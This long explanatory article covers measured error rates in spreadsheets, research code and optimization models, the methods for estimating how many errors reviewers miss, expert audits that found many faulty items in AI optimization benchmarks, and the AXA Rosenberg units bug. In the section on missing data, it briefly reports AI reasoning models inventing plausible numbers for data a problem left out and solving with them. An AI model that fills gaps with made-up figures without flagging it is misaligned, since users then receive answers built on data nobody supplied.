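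The Tuck group examined 270,722 formulas and judged 4,855 of them, or 1.79 percent, to be errors. Bradley and McDaid report that the rate fell to 0.87 percent when the group counted only cells that gave a wrong result and left out those that were merely poor practice. The distinction matters a good deal because hard-coded numbers, the most common type of error, can be poor practice without making a result wrong.

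The 4,855 error cells came from 483 separate errors. Each error affected about ten cells on average, as one would expect, since copying a cell also copies its error. One spreadsheet had 1,711 of the error cells, more than a third of the total, so the average error rate is a poor guide to a typical spreadsheet.

The spreadsheets averaged about 5,400 formulas and 97 error cells, about 47 of which would give wrong results. If errors that give wrong results are copied as often as the others, those 47 cells come from about five original errors. The typical spreadsheet was smaller, with a median of 1,294 formulas. Among the spreadsheets with errors, the median number of separate errors was seven. The auditors found errors in 47 of the 50 spreadsheets, or 94 percent. This matches the Coopers and Lybrand figure only by coincidence, because the Tuck group counted hard-coded numbers that Coopers and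 Lybrand would have ignored.

Most of the formulas used to calculate the 1.79 percent rate were copies, which may explain why it is much lower than the 3.9 percent from laboratories. The two checking programs recognize copies in different ways, so they counted different medians of 105 and 193 unique formulas per spreadsheet. Seven errors among that many unique formulas would be 4 to 7 percent. Excluding hard-coding, which accounted for 38 percent of the separate errors, lowers the range to about 2 to 4 percent. These estimates are rough because they divide one median by another, and the lower range leaves out some hard-coded numbers that do give wrong results. Still, the Tuck data seem compatible with the rate at which Panko says people make errors when they write something for the first time.

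### What Panko and the Tuck group still dispute

Both sides accept that a small percentage of cells contain errors and that most large spreadsheets contain at least one. They disagree about how to turn these findings into a usable number.

Panko argues from human error research as a whole, which would lead him to expect spreadsheet errors to be common even if nobody had audited a spreadsheet. On this view, flaws in individual audits do not matter much.

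The Tuck group doubts that laboratory results apply to working spreadsheets. It quotes the psychologist James Reason's warning that the more closely an experimenter controls the causes of an error, the more artificial the conditions usually become. The group also suggests that working spreadsheets may improve over time as people find errors, in which case the error rate for newly built models would overstate the rate for established ones.

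Teo and Tan's experiment casts some doubt on this last idea. When the students went back to change assumptions, they corrected 39 percent of their mechanical errors and 30 percent of their logic errors and omissions, but they made so many new errors that the total rose. A company that relies on a spreadsheet may take more care than students doing an exercise, but people who use a model also change it, and they can make new errors each time they do.

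The error rate per original formula or line is more useful than the 94 percent figure for comparing spreadsheets with other kinds of model, because it does not depend on how large the spreadsheets were or how often their builders copied formulas. The evidence for a rate of a few percent comes from several kinds of work, and the criticism of the field audits does not apply to most of it. The 94 percent figure comes from a particular collection of mostly large spreadsheets that accountants, consultants and tax inspectors had some reason to examine.

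These data are old. Panko's 2016 review used field audits from 1995 to 2001 and code inspection results from 1986 to 2006, and the Tuck audits date from 2008 or earlier. They cannot show whether newer software or AI tools that write formulas have changed the error rate. If Panko is right that the errors come from how people think, newer software alone should not have changed the rate much.

### Differences between organizations

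In the Tuck group's audit of 25 spreadsheets, where the developers helped decide what was an error, nine had no confirmed errors. Five of the nine came from one organization and were the only spreadsheets it supplied. This is unlikely to be chance. If the five organizations each supplied five spreadsheets, and the nine without errors were distributed among them at random, an organization would have a full set without errors only about once in 80 times. Its staff may have been more careful, or its spreadsheets may have been simpler. Its developers may also have been less willing to admit mistakes, which would have lowered the count.

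Bradley and McDaid suggest that auditors should use such knowledge. In their method, an auditor begins with an estimate based on experience of the organization and the developer, and corrects it while checking formulas. An auditor who expects a 5 percent error rate might treat that belief as equal to having already checked 100 formulas and found five errors. The estimate at any point is then:

(5 + errors found) / (100 + formulas checked)

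The estimate falls to 5/200, or 2.5 percent, if the next 100 unique formulas contain no errors, and rises to 7.5 percent if they contain ten. The method requires the auditor to find every error in the formulas checked, which Bradley and McDaid admit is extremely difficult.

Researchers tested a method for judging a spreadsheet's error rate by checking some of its formulas. They used three spreadsheets that one college had for managing research funding, and set 5 percent as the highest acceptable error rate. In one spreadsheet, after about 100 unique formulas had been checked, the method gave a probability of more than 95 percent that the error rate in the rest was acceptable. In another, the probability was only 20 percent when the check ended. Knowing which organization a spreadsheet came from would therefore not have been enough to predict the result.

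The three workbooks in Vienna varied even more, with errors in 0.08, 1.3 and 6.7 percent of non-empty cells, probably partly because they were at different stages of development. Staff had recently redesigned the workbook with the lowest rate, and the one with the highest was still being built. An average of 3 percent would have been a poor forecast for any of the three.

### Professional software and research code

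Professional software is tested more heavily, so it has a much lower error rate by the time people use it. Panko reports that about a third of software development effort goes into formal testing, and that 0.1 to 0.3 percent of lines still contain errors afterwards. That is about a tenth of the rate that inspectors find in new code. At 0.2 percent, a 100-line program has an 18 percent chance of containing at least one error, and a 1,000-line program has an 86 percent chance. These probabilities again assume that errors are independent, and the 0.1 to 0.3 percent estimate dates from 1992.

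Researchers who write code for their own analyses are a closer comparison for people who write evaluation code, since they are skilled but often don't test their programs as a software company would. In *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability* (2024), Abel Brodeur and many colleagues checked 110 papers from leading economics and political science journals and found coding errors in about 25 percent of them, excluding minor problems such as missing software packages and broken file paths. Some papers had several errors.

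This is much lower than 94 percent, but social scientists are not necessarily more careful than accountants, because the share of papers with errors also depends on how long the programs are and how thoroughly someone reads them. At the error rate that remains after professional testing, a 150-line program would have about a 26 percent chance of containing an error. The code behind a published paper is often longer than that, so Brodeur and colleagues probably missed some errors. They also computationally reproduced the published results for more than 85 percent of the papers, but a successful rerun is weak evidence that the code is right, because a program with a mistake will usually give the same wrong answer every time.

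## How many errors reviewers miss

Auditors can report only the errors they find, so the error rate from a field audit of working spreadsheets is a lower bound, provided that everything they counted really was an error. But most of the issues the Tuck group raised in its 25 spreadsheets turned out not to be errors. Auditors can settle doubtful cases by asking the developer, but this doesn't reveal the errors they haven't noticed.

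The measured error rate also depends on who checks the spreadsheets and how. Panko compares field audits by how much effort they took. Auditors who spent about a week on each spreadsheet found errors in 1.2 to 2.5 percent of cells. The Tuck group spent a little over three hours on each and found errors in 0.9 percent, excluding hard-coded numbers. Clermont and colleagues, who relied on checking software, found 0.4 percent. This pattern is consistent with more effort finding more errors, but the audits covered different spreadsheets and used different denominators, so effort may explain only part of the gap. A first count of errors can also be too low in AI evaluation, as auditors later found with FrontierMath, a set of hard math problems for testing AI systems.

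In *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, Aurigemma and Panko (2010) suspect that the Tuck auditors worked too fast. Software reviewers find fewer errors when they read more than 100 to 200 lines an hour. But the median Tuck spreadsheet had at most 193 unique formulas, few enough to read in three hours at the recommended speed, which weakens this objection. Their other objection, which is harder to answer, is that the auditors received the 50 files without any explanation of what the spreadsheets were for. A reviewer who doesn't know what a model should do will have trouble noticing that it does something else.

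### Experiments with planted errors

Researchers measure detection directly by planting a known number of errors in a spreadsheet and asking people to find them. The detection rate is the percentage of planted errors that a person finds.

Dennis Galletta and colleagues ran two of the early experiments. In the first, participants found about 55 percent of the errors. In the second, reported in *Spreadsheet Presentation and Error Detection* (Galletta, Hartzel and colleagues, 1996), 113 MBA students looked for eight errors and found about half. Some had the spreadsheet on screen and others on paper, and only some could see the formulas. According to Powell and colleagues, the students who could see the formulas found no more errors than those who saw only the numbers, which suggests that people may not check formulas even when they can see them.

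Howe and Simkin's participants did better, finding 67 percent of the errors. Panko (1999), in *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, gave 60 students a spreadsheet with eight errors and took steps to keep them from hurrying. Working alone, they found 63 percent. Across nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants in total, Panko reports that reviewers working alone found an average of 60 percent of errors and missed 40 percent.

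It is unclear how much expertise helps. Powell and colleagues say that knowledge of both accounting and spreadsheets contributed to success in Galletta's first experiment. But Panko (2007), in *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing*, reports that certified accountants in that experiment found slightly more errors than MBA students, while experienced spreadsheet users finished sooner than inexperienced ones but found no more errors. In a later web survey by Purser and Chadwick, however, experienced users found a much higher share of errors than novices.

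### Anderson's errors, one by one

An average of 60 percent hides large differences between errors. Warren Anderson, in a 2004 master's thesis at Massey University in New Zealand, extended the spreadsheet from Galletta's second experiment and planted new errors in it. The 65 reviewers had used spreadsheets for an average of 6.8 years. Panko gives the number of planted errors as 14, but the results that Aurigemma and Panko reproduce have 15 entries, two of them for the same function:

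| Planted error | Reviewers who found it |
|---|---|
| Formula leaves out a variable | 58% |
| Range is incorrect | 57% |
| Sum includes extra cells | 57% |
| Formula does its operations in the wrong order | 57% |
| Formula contains 25 instead of the cell reference C25 | 55% |
| Range is incomplete | 52% |
| Error with COUNTIF, which counts cells that meet a condition | 51% |
| Formula adds the wrong cell | 42% |
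| Formula adds instead of multiplying | 38% |
| Typing error in the data | 32% |
| Formula sums values it should not | 17% |
| Number stored as text | 15% |
| Another error with COUNTIF | 8% |
| Error with VLOOKUP, which looks up a value in a table | 6% |
| Year 2000 date problem | 2% |

Half of Panko's 14 errors were each found by fewer than 40 percent of the reviewers, and the three hardest were each found by fewer than 10 percent. Forty-two percent missed even the easiest one. Nobody found all 14, and the 2 percent who found the date problem were probably one person.

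The reviewers were not beginners, but they found only 37 percent of the errors on average, far less than the 60 percent in Panko's summary. The three hardest errors explain only part of the gap, since reviewers found an average of 44 percent of the other twelve. Anderson had people work in a simulated version of Excel to record what they did, and some may have found it awkward. Whatever the reason, a detection rate from one set of planted errors may not apply to another.

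The main weakness of seeding is that realistic errors are hard to invent, which according to Aurigemma and Panko is a long-standing problem for software engineers. People tend to plant errors that are simple to define, and they may not think of some kinds that occur naturally. It is easy to plant a wrong reference, but much harder to imitate a builder who has misunderstood depreciation and designed half the sheet around that mistake.

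Aurigemma and Panko therefore tested people on errors that others had made by accident. They used 44 spreadsheets in which students had tried to project two years of income for a maker of microwave slow cookers. The exercise had a known solution, so the researchers could identify all 97 errors. Each spreadsheet went to a different student, who was told only that it might or might not be correct. The reviewers found 54 errors, or 56 percent.

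That is close to the average for planted errors, so the average does not seem to be just a result of planting the errors. However, both kinds of experiment mostly used small spreadsheets, and the reviewers of the slow-cooker models were undergraduates. A large company spreadsheet might be harder to check, but its reviewers may know the business well enough to recognize an implausible figure.

### Reviewers of software

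People who review program code on their own seem to do worse than spreadsheet reviewers. Panko estimates that they find 20 to 40 percent of errors, based on experiments from 1978 to 1997. In Johnson and Tjahjono's experiment, individuals found only 23 percent of the planted errors. But in *Thinking is Bad*, Panko (2008) gave a range of 40 to 60 percent for single reviewers of software, which would put them only slightly below spreadsheet reviewers.

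The lower range is plausible, since a small spreadsheet displays the result of every step and program code usually doesn't. If that range is right, a reviewer working alone on a program with ten errors would miss six to eight of them. Panko says software companies inspect code in teams because detection rates are this low. Reward functions and evaluation code are programs, so the software figures are the closer comparison. But those figures are old, and they describe people reading code without the tools programmers have now.

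### Why omissions are the hardest to find

Panko roughly estimates that reviewers find 85 to 99 percent of slips (such as typing mistakes), 40 to 60 percent of wrong formulas, and approximately none of the errors in the overall model, which include omissions and incorrect requirements.

Proofreading has a similar pattern. People notice 85 to 95 percent of spelling mistakes that produce a non-word, such as "ther" for "there", but only about 70 percent of those that produce another real word, such as "love" for "live". A non-word looks wrong in any sentence, but to notice a wrong real word, the reader has to know what the sentence was supposed to mean.

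An omission leaves nothing in the sheet for a reviewer to check. Suppose a company has ten important costs and the developer forgets one. The sheet has nine rows of costs, and all the formulas are correct, including the total. A reviewer could check every cell and find nothing wrong. To notice the missing cost, the reviewer must know the company's costs and compare them with the sheet. Even that won't help if the developer and the reviewer both misread the same instructions. Allwood's students had the same problem with their own work and noticed none of the steps they had skipped.

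Anderson's reviewers found the formula that left out a variable more often than any other error, which seems to contradict this. But that omission was inside a formula, where a person reading "price times" would expect another term, or could compare the formula with the labels around it. A missing row gives no such clue. Aurigemma and Panko say that neither Anderson's study nor an earlier study of software checking planted many errors in which required logic was missing altogether. The seeding experiments may therefore overstate how well reviewers find omissions.

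In the slow-cooker experiment, which used natural errors, reviewers found 69 percent of execution errors, in which the builder planned the right entry but made it wrongly, and 48 percent of planning errors, in which the plan itself was wrong. This is some evidence for the difference Panko expects. But 48 percent is far above his figure of approximately zero, probably because a wrong plan often produces a visible formula that a reviewer can recognize as wrong. Panko calls his numbers rough, so the figure of approximately zero is best read as a warning about things missing from a model.

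### Why people trust their own checking

People who build and check spreadsheets underestimate how many errors they miss. In the experiment where 86 percent of participants had made an error, participants put the chance that they had made one at 18 percent on average. Panko found that reviewers who inspected a spreadsheet alone were also overconfident. In an unpublished study that Panko describes, developers often said they did not see how their spreadsheet could contain an error after they had spent "so much time" testing it, although they always added that everyone makes mistakes. When asked whether they had spent 20 to 40 percent of their time on testing, as software developers might, they typically thought the idea was crazy.

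Managers seem more willing to acknowledge the risk in general. In interviews by Caulkins and colleagues, 25 of 44 managers agreed that spreadsheet errors were a significant threat to decisions, so people may be overconfident mostly about their own work. Powell and colleagues know of only one study suggesting that spreadsheet errors are not a problem. In that study, Nardi and Miller concluded that users routinely track down errors before they do harm, but they relied on what developers said about their spreadsheets and did not audit them.

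Panko's explanation is that people remember the errors they fixed and never see the rest. Someone who corrects six mistakes in an afternoon will remember being careful and successful, whether they missed two others or twenty. Panko points out that checking increases confidence whatever the result. People who find a few errors think they are good at finding them, and people who find none conclude that the spreadsheet is correct.

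Mistakes often feel the same as correct answers, which makes them harder to catch. Panko borrows an example from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. About half of people immediately say that the ball costs ten cents and feel quite sure of it, but it costs five. Allwood observed something similar in students solving mathematical problems. Many of the errors they missed had aroused no suspicion, and they caught many others only because they paused to check their work for no particular reason.

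A programming error often makes the program crash, as Aurigemma and Panko note, but a spreadsheet error usually just produces a wrong number, which users may not recognize as wrong. Developers can therefore work for years without learning how many errors they make. They may also underestimate how small error rates add up. Panko says that many people, when told that 5 percent of formulas are wrong, guess that a spreadsheet has a 15 or 20 percent chance of containing an error, but the chance is already 40 percent with only ten formulas.

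This account fits the results, although Panko supports it mostly with research on perception and on other tasks. In one such study, of how often drivers press the wrong pedal, the project's director worried that the mistake would be too rare to measure, but it happened about once an hour. If drivers notice so few of their own mistakes, people who write formulas plausibly do too. A developer's confidence is therefore poor evidence of how many errors remain, and there are several methods for estimating the number without relying on it.

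### Dividing by the detection rate

The simplest way to estimate the total number of errors is to divide the number found by the detection rate. If a reviewer who usually finds 60 percent of errors finds 12, the spreadsheet probably had about 12 / 0.6 = 20, so about eight are left. If the detection rate is really 40 percent, the spreadsheet had about 30, and about 18 are left. The estimate of remaining errors therefore depends heavily on the detection rate, which is uncertain.

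The calculation works better when done separately for each type of error. If a reviewer finds nine slips and five wrong formulas, and the detection rates are 90 percent for slips and 50 percent for wrong formulas, the spreadsheet probably had ten of each. One slip and five wrong formulas would then remain, even though the reviewer found more slips than wrong formulas. The method fails for things missing from the model, because the reviewer has found none and the detection rate is about zero, so the calculation would divide zero by about zero.

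A team can also measure the detection rate on the model it is reviewing by having one person plant errors and another look for them. According to Aurigemma and Panko, Mills developed this technique for software in 1972. If the second person finds six of ten planted errors, the detection rate is 60%, so finding 12 errors that nobody planted again implies about 20 original errors. The team doesn't need a rate from laboratory experiments, but the method works only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. Aurigemma and Panko say such estimates have been successful for errors that are easy to find and unsuccessful for difficult ones.

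### Comparing two reviewers

Another method, capture-recapture, needs no planted errors. It is named after the way biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose reviewer A finds 20 errors, reviewer B, working separately, finds 15, and 10 errors are on both lists. B found 10 of A's 20 errors, or half. If B also found half of all the errors in the spreadsheet, then B's 15 errors are half the total, and the total is 30. In general:

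estimated total = (errors A found × errors B found) / errors both found

Here the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30 errors. The reviewers found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different errors between them, so they missed an estimated five. With such small numbers, the estimate is fragile. If the lists had shared eight errors instead of ten, the reviewers would have found 27, and the estimate of missed errors would rise to about ten.

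The method assumes that reviewer B is as likely to find an error reviewer A missed as one A found. That is rarely true, because some errors are easy for everyone to find. Both reviewers find these, so their lists overlap a lot and the method underestimates how many errors are left.

For example, suppose a spreadsheet has 60 errors. Ten are so easy that every reviewer finds them, and each reviewer has a one-in-five chance of finding each of the other 50. Two reviewers would typically each find the ten easy errors and ten hard ones. About two of the hard errors would be the same, so 12 errors would be on both lists. The estimated total is 20 × 20 / 12, or about 33. Since the reviewers have found 28 different errors, they would conclude that about five remain, when the real number is 32.

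Anderson's results, with detection rates from 2 to 58 percent, suggest that real errors vary enough for this to matter. Omissions that no reviewer can see do not affect the estimate, however many there are. The estimate can also be too high if one reviewer concentrates on formulas and the other on data, because their lists will then overlap very little. When both do the same job, though, the estimate is more likely to be too low, so it is safer to treat it as a minimum.

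Panko complains that no field audit in his review had several inspectors examine the spreadsheet separately and report the errors each one found, which would have made it possible to estimate how many errors they missed. Bradley and McDaid came close when they audited a college's three research-funding spreadsheets. Two people analyzed the spreadsheets independently, then compared results and agreed on the errors. The overlap between their original lists would have been enough to make such an estimate.

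### Estimating errors in cells nobody has checked

Bradley and McDaid were trying to solve a different problem: estimating the error rate in the part of a spreadsheet that nobody has checked yet. Their way of correcting an initial estimate, known as Bayesian updating, represents the reviewer's belief as a beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible error rate is. Two numbers, α and β, set its shape. For an error rate θ between 0 and 1, the height of the curve is proportional to:

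θ^(α − 1) × (1 − θ)^(β − 1)

The average of the distribution is α / (α + β), where α works like a count of wrong cells and β like a count of correct ones.

In their example, a spreadsheet has 900 formula cells and an expert expects a high error rate, around 20 percent. The starting belief, or prior, is Beta(2, 8), which is like having already checked ten cells and found two errors. The reviewer then tests 20 cells and finds two errors among them. To update the belief, the reviewer adds the two wrong cells to α and the 18 correct ones to β:

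Beta(2 + 2, 8 + 18) = Beta(4, 26)

The average of this new belief, or posterior, is 4/30, so the estimated error rate has fallen from 20 to about 13 percent. The reviewer is also more certain, since the standard deviation has fallen from about 12 percentage points to 6. At an error rate of about 13 percent, the 880 untested cells would contain about 117 errors. Bradley and McDaid give about 96 as the most likely number, with up to about 320 possible. The most likely number is below the average because the curve has a long tail toward high error rates.

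This calculation assumes that the reviewer finds every error, so it treats the 18 cells in which the reviewer found nothing as correct. If the reviewer finds only 60 percent of errors, the 20 cells probably contained about 3.3 errors. A rough correction would add 3.3 to α instead of 2, which gives an estimated error rate of about 18 percent. With a detection rate of 40 percent, the 20 cells probably contained five errors, and the estimate rises to 7/30, or 23 percent. The same test result would then raise the estimated error rate above what the expert had expected instead of lowering it.

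The estimate also leaves out errors still present in the 20 tested cells, and omissions, which have no cell to test. It depends on the tested cells being typical of the rest. Bradley and McDaid worked through their own spreadsheets in order, starting with the first sheet, but suggest that choosing formulas at random might be better. The method can still help a reviewer decide whether a spreadsheet needs more checking. But a reviewer who doesn't correct for missed errors will tend to stop too early, and the worse they are at finding errors, the sooner they will tend to stop.

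## Errors in optimization models

Researchers have audited companies' working spreadsheets for decades, but there seems to be no comparable audit of working optimization models. One may exist in an operations research journal or a government's review of its own models. The people who build these models have also received little attention. Lawless, Schoeffer and Udell (2025) interviewed 15 of them for *It Was a Magical Box* and knew of no earlier study of how such developers work.

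The closest thing to a measured error rate for optimization models comes from experts who rechecked collections of practice problems. Developers' accounts and one well-documented failure add some detail. A small example shows why people notice some errors immediately but can miss others for years.

### Desks and bookcases

A workshop earns 40 on each desk and 30 on each bookcase. It can pack at most 100 pieces a week. A desk takes two hours of labor and a bookcase takes one, and the workshop has 150 hours. If x is the number of desks and y the number of bookcases, neither of which can be negative, the model is:

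maximize 40x + 30y

subject to x + y ≤ 100 and 2x + y ≤ 150

If the workshop made only bookcases, it could make 100, earn 3,000 and have 50 hours left over. Replacing a bookcase with a desk takes one more hour and earns 10 more. The workshop can do this 50 times before it runs out of hours, so the best plan is 50 desks and 50 bookcases, which earn 3,500. To make another desk, the workshop would have to make two fewer bookcases, losing 60 to gain 40.

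Suppose someone types 45 instead of 40 for the profit on a desk. The profit forecast is wrong, but the plan stays the same because a desk is still worth more than one bookcase and less than two. If someone instead types 90 rather than 30 for a bookcase, the solver recommends 100 bookcases. The model shows a profit of 9,000, but the plan earns 3,000, which is 500 less than the workshop could have made.

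Typing 3 instead of 30 also costs the workshop 500, but this mistake is much harder to catch. Bookcases now look almost worthless, so the solver's plan is to make 75 desks and nothing else. The model predicts a profit of 3,000, and the workshop does earn 3,000, because the plan leaves out bookcases, whose profit was entered wrongly. A manager who compared the forecast with the accounts would find no discrepancy.

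| Mistake | Plan | Profit shown | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 desks, 50 bookcases | 3,500 | Earns 3,500 |
| 45 for 40 | 50 desks, 50 bookcases | 3,750 | Earns 3,500 |
| 90 for 30 | 100 bookcases | 9,000 | Earns 3,000 |
| 3 for 30 | 75 desks | 3,000 | Earns 3,000 |
| No labor limit | 100 desks | 4,000 | Needs 200 hours of labor |
| "Minimize" for "maximize" | Nothing | 0 | Nobody would follow it |
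| A contract for 8 desks entered as 80 | None | None | Solver finds no possible plan |
| "At least" for "at most" in both limits | None | None | Solver finds no upper limit on profit |

The last two mistakes stop the solver. The first makes the model infeasible, meaning no plan satisfies all the constraints, because 80 desks would take 160 hours. The second makes it unbounded, meaning profit can grow without limit. Anyone would reject a plan to make nothing. The missing labor limit produces a normal-looking answer, but the foreman would object when asked for 100 desks. The errors most likely to go unnoticed are those that produce a reasonable-looking plan the workshop can carry out.

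Brown and Rosenthal (2008), in *Optimization Tradecraft*, recommend simple arithmetic to catch some of these. For instance, they ask how many cars one could build with all the steel made this year. If the model's figures imply 2.1 cars, or 10 trillion, something is wrong with the data or with how the model describes steel use. In the workshop, 100 pieces at no more than 40 each can't earn more than 4,000, so a profit of 9,000 is impossible. However, a checker who took the profits from the model's own input table would calculate a limit of 9,000 and see no problem. The test would also not catch the 3, which makes the profit too low.

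A wrong model can give the right answer. If the workshop has a contract for at least 8 desks and the model leaves it out, the solver will still recommend 50 of each. The omission will matter only if prices change enough that the solver recommends fewer than 8 desks.

### Error rates in problem sets

Researchers use sets of word problems to test how well AI systems write optimization models. Each item describes a decision, such as how to ship goods at the lowest cost, and comes with the value of the best plan. In *A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets LLMs*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2025) had 11 experts look for errors in seven of these sets, with at least three experts checking each error. In six of the seven sets, more than 15 percent of the items were faulty, and the true rates may be higher.

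| Problem set | Items | Average number of variables and constraints | Faulty items (at least) | Implied error rate per variable or constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL4Opt | 289 | 5.6 | 26% | 5.3% |
| IndustryOR | 100 | 14.1 | 54% | 5.4% |
| EasyLP | 652 | 7.1 | 8% | 1.2% |
| ComplexLP | 211 | 13.4 | 24% | 2.0% |
| ReSocratic | 605 | 7.5 | 16% | 2.3% |
| NLP4LP | 269 | 5.6 | 22% | 4.3% |
| ComplexOR | 37 | 6.0 | 24% | 4.5% |

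The last column gives a rough estimate of the error rate per variable or constraint that would produce the observed share of faulty items, using the formula for independent errors in reverse. The estimates run from about 1 to 5 percent, the same range Panko gives for actions that take some thought. The match may be partly luck, because writing a constraint is not a standard unit of work and many of the errors were in the wording or the data. Still, it suggests that half the items in a set can be faulty without anyone having been unusually careless.

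A second team rechecked three sets for Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *OptiMind*, who were training a small AI model to write optimization models. Professors and doctoral students in operations research went through each set four times over a month. They found that 50 percent of the items in IndustryOR, about half of those in Mamo-Complex (another name for ComplexLP) and 41 percent of those in OptMATH needed correction or clarification. Some items had more than one problem:

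| Problem | IndustryOR (100 items) | Mamo-Complex (211) | OptMATH (about 166) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 25 | 42 | 10 |
| Missing data | 0 | 15 | 48 |
| Unclear whether fractions are allowed | 4 | 43 | 0 |
| Ambiguous wording | 11 | 3 | 11 |
| No possible plan | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Other | 13 | 4 | 1 |
| Items with any problem | 50 | 106 | 68 |

The two teams nearly agree about IndustryOR, but for Mamo-Complex the second team's figure is twice the first's. Much of the gap could come from 43 items that didn't make clear whether an answer could include fractions of a unit. Other experts might reasonably have accepted those items, and without them the second team's figure would fall to about 30 percent. The second team may also have found more because it checked four times. It even found five remaining problems in a version of IndustryOR that another group had already corrected.

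If only wrong answers count, the rates are 25, 20 and 6 percent. One of these wrong answers is easy to check by hand. The problem is to find the cheapest way to move medical supplies among eight cities, two with supplies to spare and two that need them. Sending two units from City 6 to City 3 costs 1 per unit, and sending one unit from City 2 to City 0 costs 2. That meets every need at a cost of 4, but the answer key listed 6, so an AI system that found the cheapest plan would have been marked wrong.

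Some of the errors were obvious but had gone uncorrected. One IndustryOR item asks for a schedule that keeps one student on duty in a university computer lab for 14 hours a day, Monday to Friday. On Monday, Wednesday and Friday, no two students have 14 free hours between them, so each of those days needs at least three students. Tuesday and Thursday need at least two each. The week therefore needs at least 13 shifts, but the problem allows six students only two shifts each, or 12 in total. Running the problem through a solver would have shown that no schedule exists, yet the item had an answer of 472.3.

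Missing data was less obvious in practice. An OptMATH problem about assigning aircraft gives the cost of flying one aircraft on two routes, then adds "and so on" without listing the other costs. When Zhang and colleagues gave such problems to OpenAI's reasoning models, the models often made up plausible numbers and used them to solve the problem. Another item required a plan that would minimize costs and maximize the area covered, without explaining how to trade one against the other.

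### Why these are not corporate models

None of these sets is a sample of models that companies use. NL4Opt comes from a competition and consists mostly of simple problems. ReSocratic used a language model to write structured solutions and then turn them into word problems. OptMATH used programs to generate problems of 53 types, such as packing a knapsack or routing trucks, and a language model to put them into words. ComplexOR draws on industrial and academic cases. IndustryOR is supposed to contain real cases from industry, but its items are short descriptions with a single answer. EasyLP and ComplexLP are the easier and harder linear problems from a collection called Mamo. NLP4LP contains mostly simple problems and keeps the numbers separate from the text.

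The problems are also small, averaging between 6 and 14 variables and constraints, while one developer in the interviews described applications with millions of variables. A large model offers far more opportunities for error, but a company that follows its model's plans may notice when they fail, whereas nobody carries out the plans from an exercise. The error rates for problem sets therefore can't show whether a typical corporate model is more or less likely to be wrong.

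Errors in the answers to optimization problems are more directly relevant to AI training, because developers also use those answers to reward models. OR-Instruct is a set of 2,700 training problems. After filling in missing data in 180 of them, Zhang and colleagues had an AI model solve each problem 64 times and took the most common answer. This answer differed from the original for 602 problems, or 22 percent. In some of these cases the new answer may be the wrong one, since experts did not check them all.

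The same project roughly indicates how many modeling errors show up when someone runs the model. The researchers gave the corrected problems to GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model, ran the programs it wrote and showed it the output so it could revise its work. In one such test, an AI model's program produced a plan that stored more goods than the warehouse could hold, and the AI model traced the error to an inequality it had written the wrong way round. Over five attempts, GPT-OSS-20B's share of correct answers rose from 66 to 72 percent on IndustryOR, from 65 to 87 percent on Mamo-Complex and from 67 to 82 percent on OptMATH.

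That amounts to removing about 17, 62 and 45 percent of the initial errors, respectively. Some of the improvement may come just from trying again, and a human expert might have recognized more of the bad plans. Even so, most errors on IndustryOR remained after four chances to review the results and correct them.

### What developers say goes wrong

Lawless and colleagues interviewed developers in fields such as health care, logistics and defense. The developers had ten years' experience on average, though six were doctoral students. One said that "99% of the time, something was not included in the model" from the customer's point of view. These formulation errors typically came to light when the customer said a proposed plan was impossible and the developer replied that nobody had mentioned the rule it broke.

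The 99 percent is a figure of speech, but the comment identifies a real difference from spreadsheets. A cost left out of a spreadsheet stays hidden. If a constraint is left out of an optimization model, the solver may produce a plan that breaks the missing rule, and someone who knows the business will see it. A cost left out of the objective is more like the spreadsheet case, because the plan is workable but worse than it could have been, so customers have little reason to object. Missing constraints may therefore be overrepresented among the errors developers remember.

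These developers mostly described informal checks. They looked at whether results made sense, which several called a "sniff test", or added constraints one at a time and watched how the plan changed. One noticed impossible pickup and delivery times by looking at a schedule. But a consultant wrote separate programs to check the input data and the solutions. The consultant also worried that people without optimization training would use AI tools to build models and get a wrong answer "and not know it".

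Data was a constant difficulty. Two developers estimated that they spent 70 percent of their time cleaning it, and another said that data is never completely accurate. As the workshop example suggests, someone who looks over the plan informally is unlikely to notice a slightly wrong cost.

Brown and Rosenthal, who worked at the US Naval Postgraduate School, drew on their experience of hundreds of projects over several decades. They describe an "astonishing number" of existing models that had no documentation and were too slow, too large or producing strange results. Without documentation, implementation errors would have been hard to identify. They acknowledge that their view may be distorted, because people mostly called them when something had gone wrong. Nobody would have called them about a model whose bad recommendations had gone unnoticed.

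Some of the problems they saw were easy to notice. Whenever modelers turned senior executives' instructions literally into constraints, no plan could satisfy them all. A harder problem to notice arose in a project with 14 objectives, ranked by importance. Its builders had given each objective a weight at least ten times that of the one below it, so the largest weight was at least ten trillion times the smallest. Computers usually store numbers to about 16 digits, and when weights are this far apart, rounding errors in the top objectives can outweigh the bottom ones. The solver may then ignore an objective that the builders wrote down correctly.

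Brown and Rosenthal also say that few analysts admit their failures and false starts. Presentations for the Edelman award, a leading prize in operations research, rarely mention them. This may be one reason so little is known about how often these models are wrong.

### AXA Rosenberg

A mismatch in units caused the optimizer at AXA Rosenberg, an investment firm, to lose part of its objective. The fullest account is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2011 order, *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC*. The firm settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

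The firm's model chose investments largely without human involvement. One part estimated what companies were worth. A second, the risk model, estimated the risks of individual stocks and "common factor" risks, which affect many stocks at once. Examples of common factor risks are a slump in the oil industry or trouble in one country. The optimizer then weighed expected performance against risk and recommended a portfolio for each client.

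In April 2007 the firm introduced a new risk model, and two programmers wrote the code that connected it to the optimizer. Some parts of the risk model produced decimals and others percentages, and an error in the code kept the optimizer from converting the decimals. A risk of 4 percent sent as 0.04, for example, would have counted as 0.04 percent. Common factor risks therefore had almost no influence on the portfolios. The equivalent error in the workshop example would be to enter the profit on desks in dollars, as 40, and the profit on bookcases in hundreds of dollars, as 0.3. The solver would recommend 75 desks, and its forecast of the profit from them would be correct.

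Nobody independently checked the programmers' work, and the simulations the firm ran before introducing the new risk model did not reveal the error. Nobody found it for more than two years, even though clients were unhappy with their returns.

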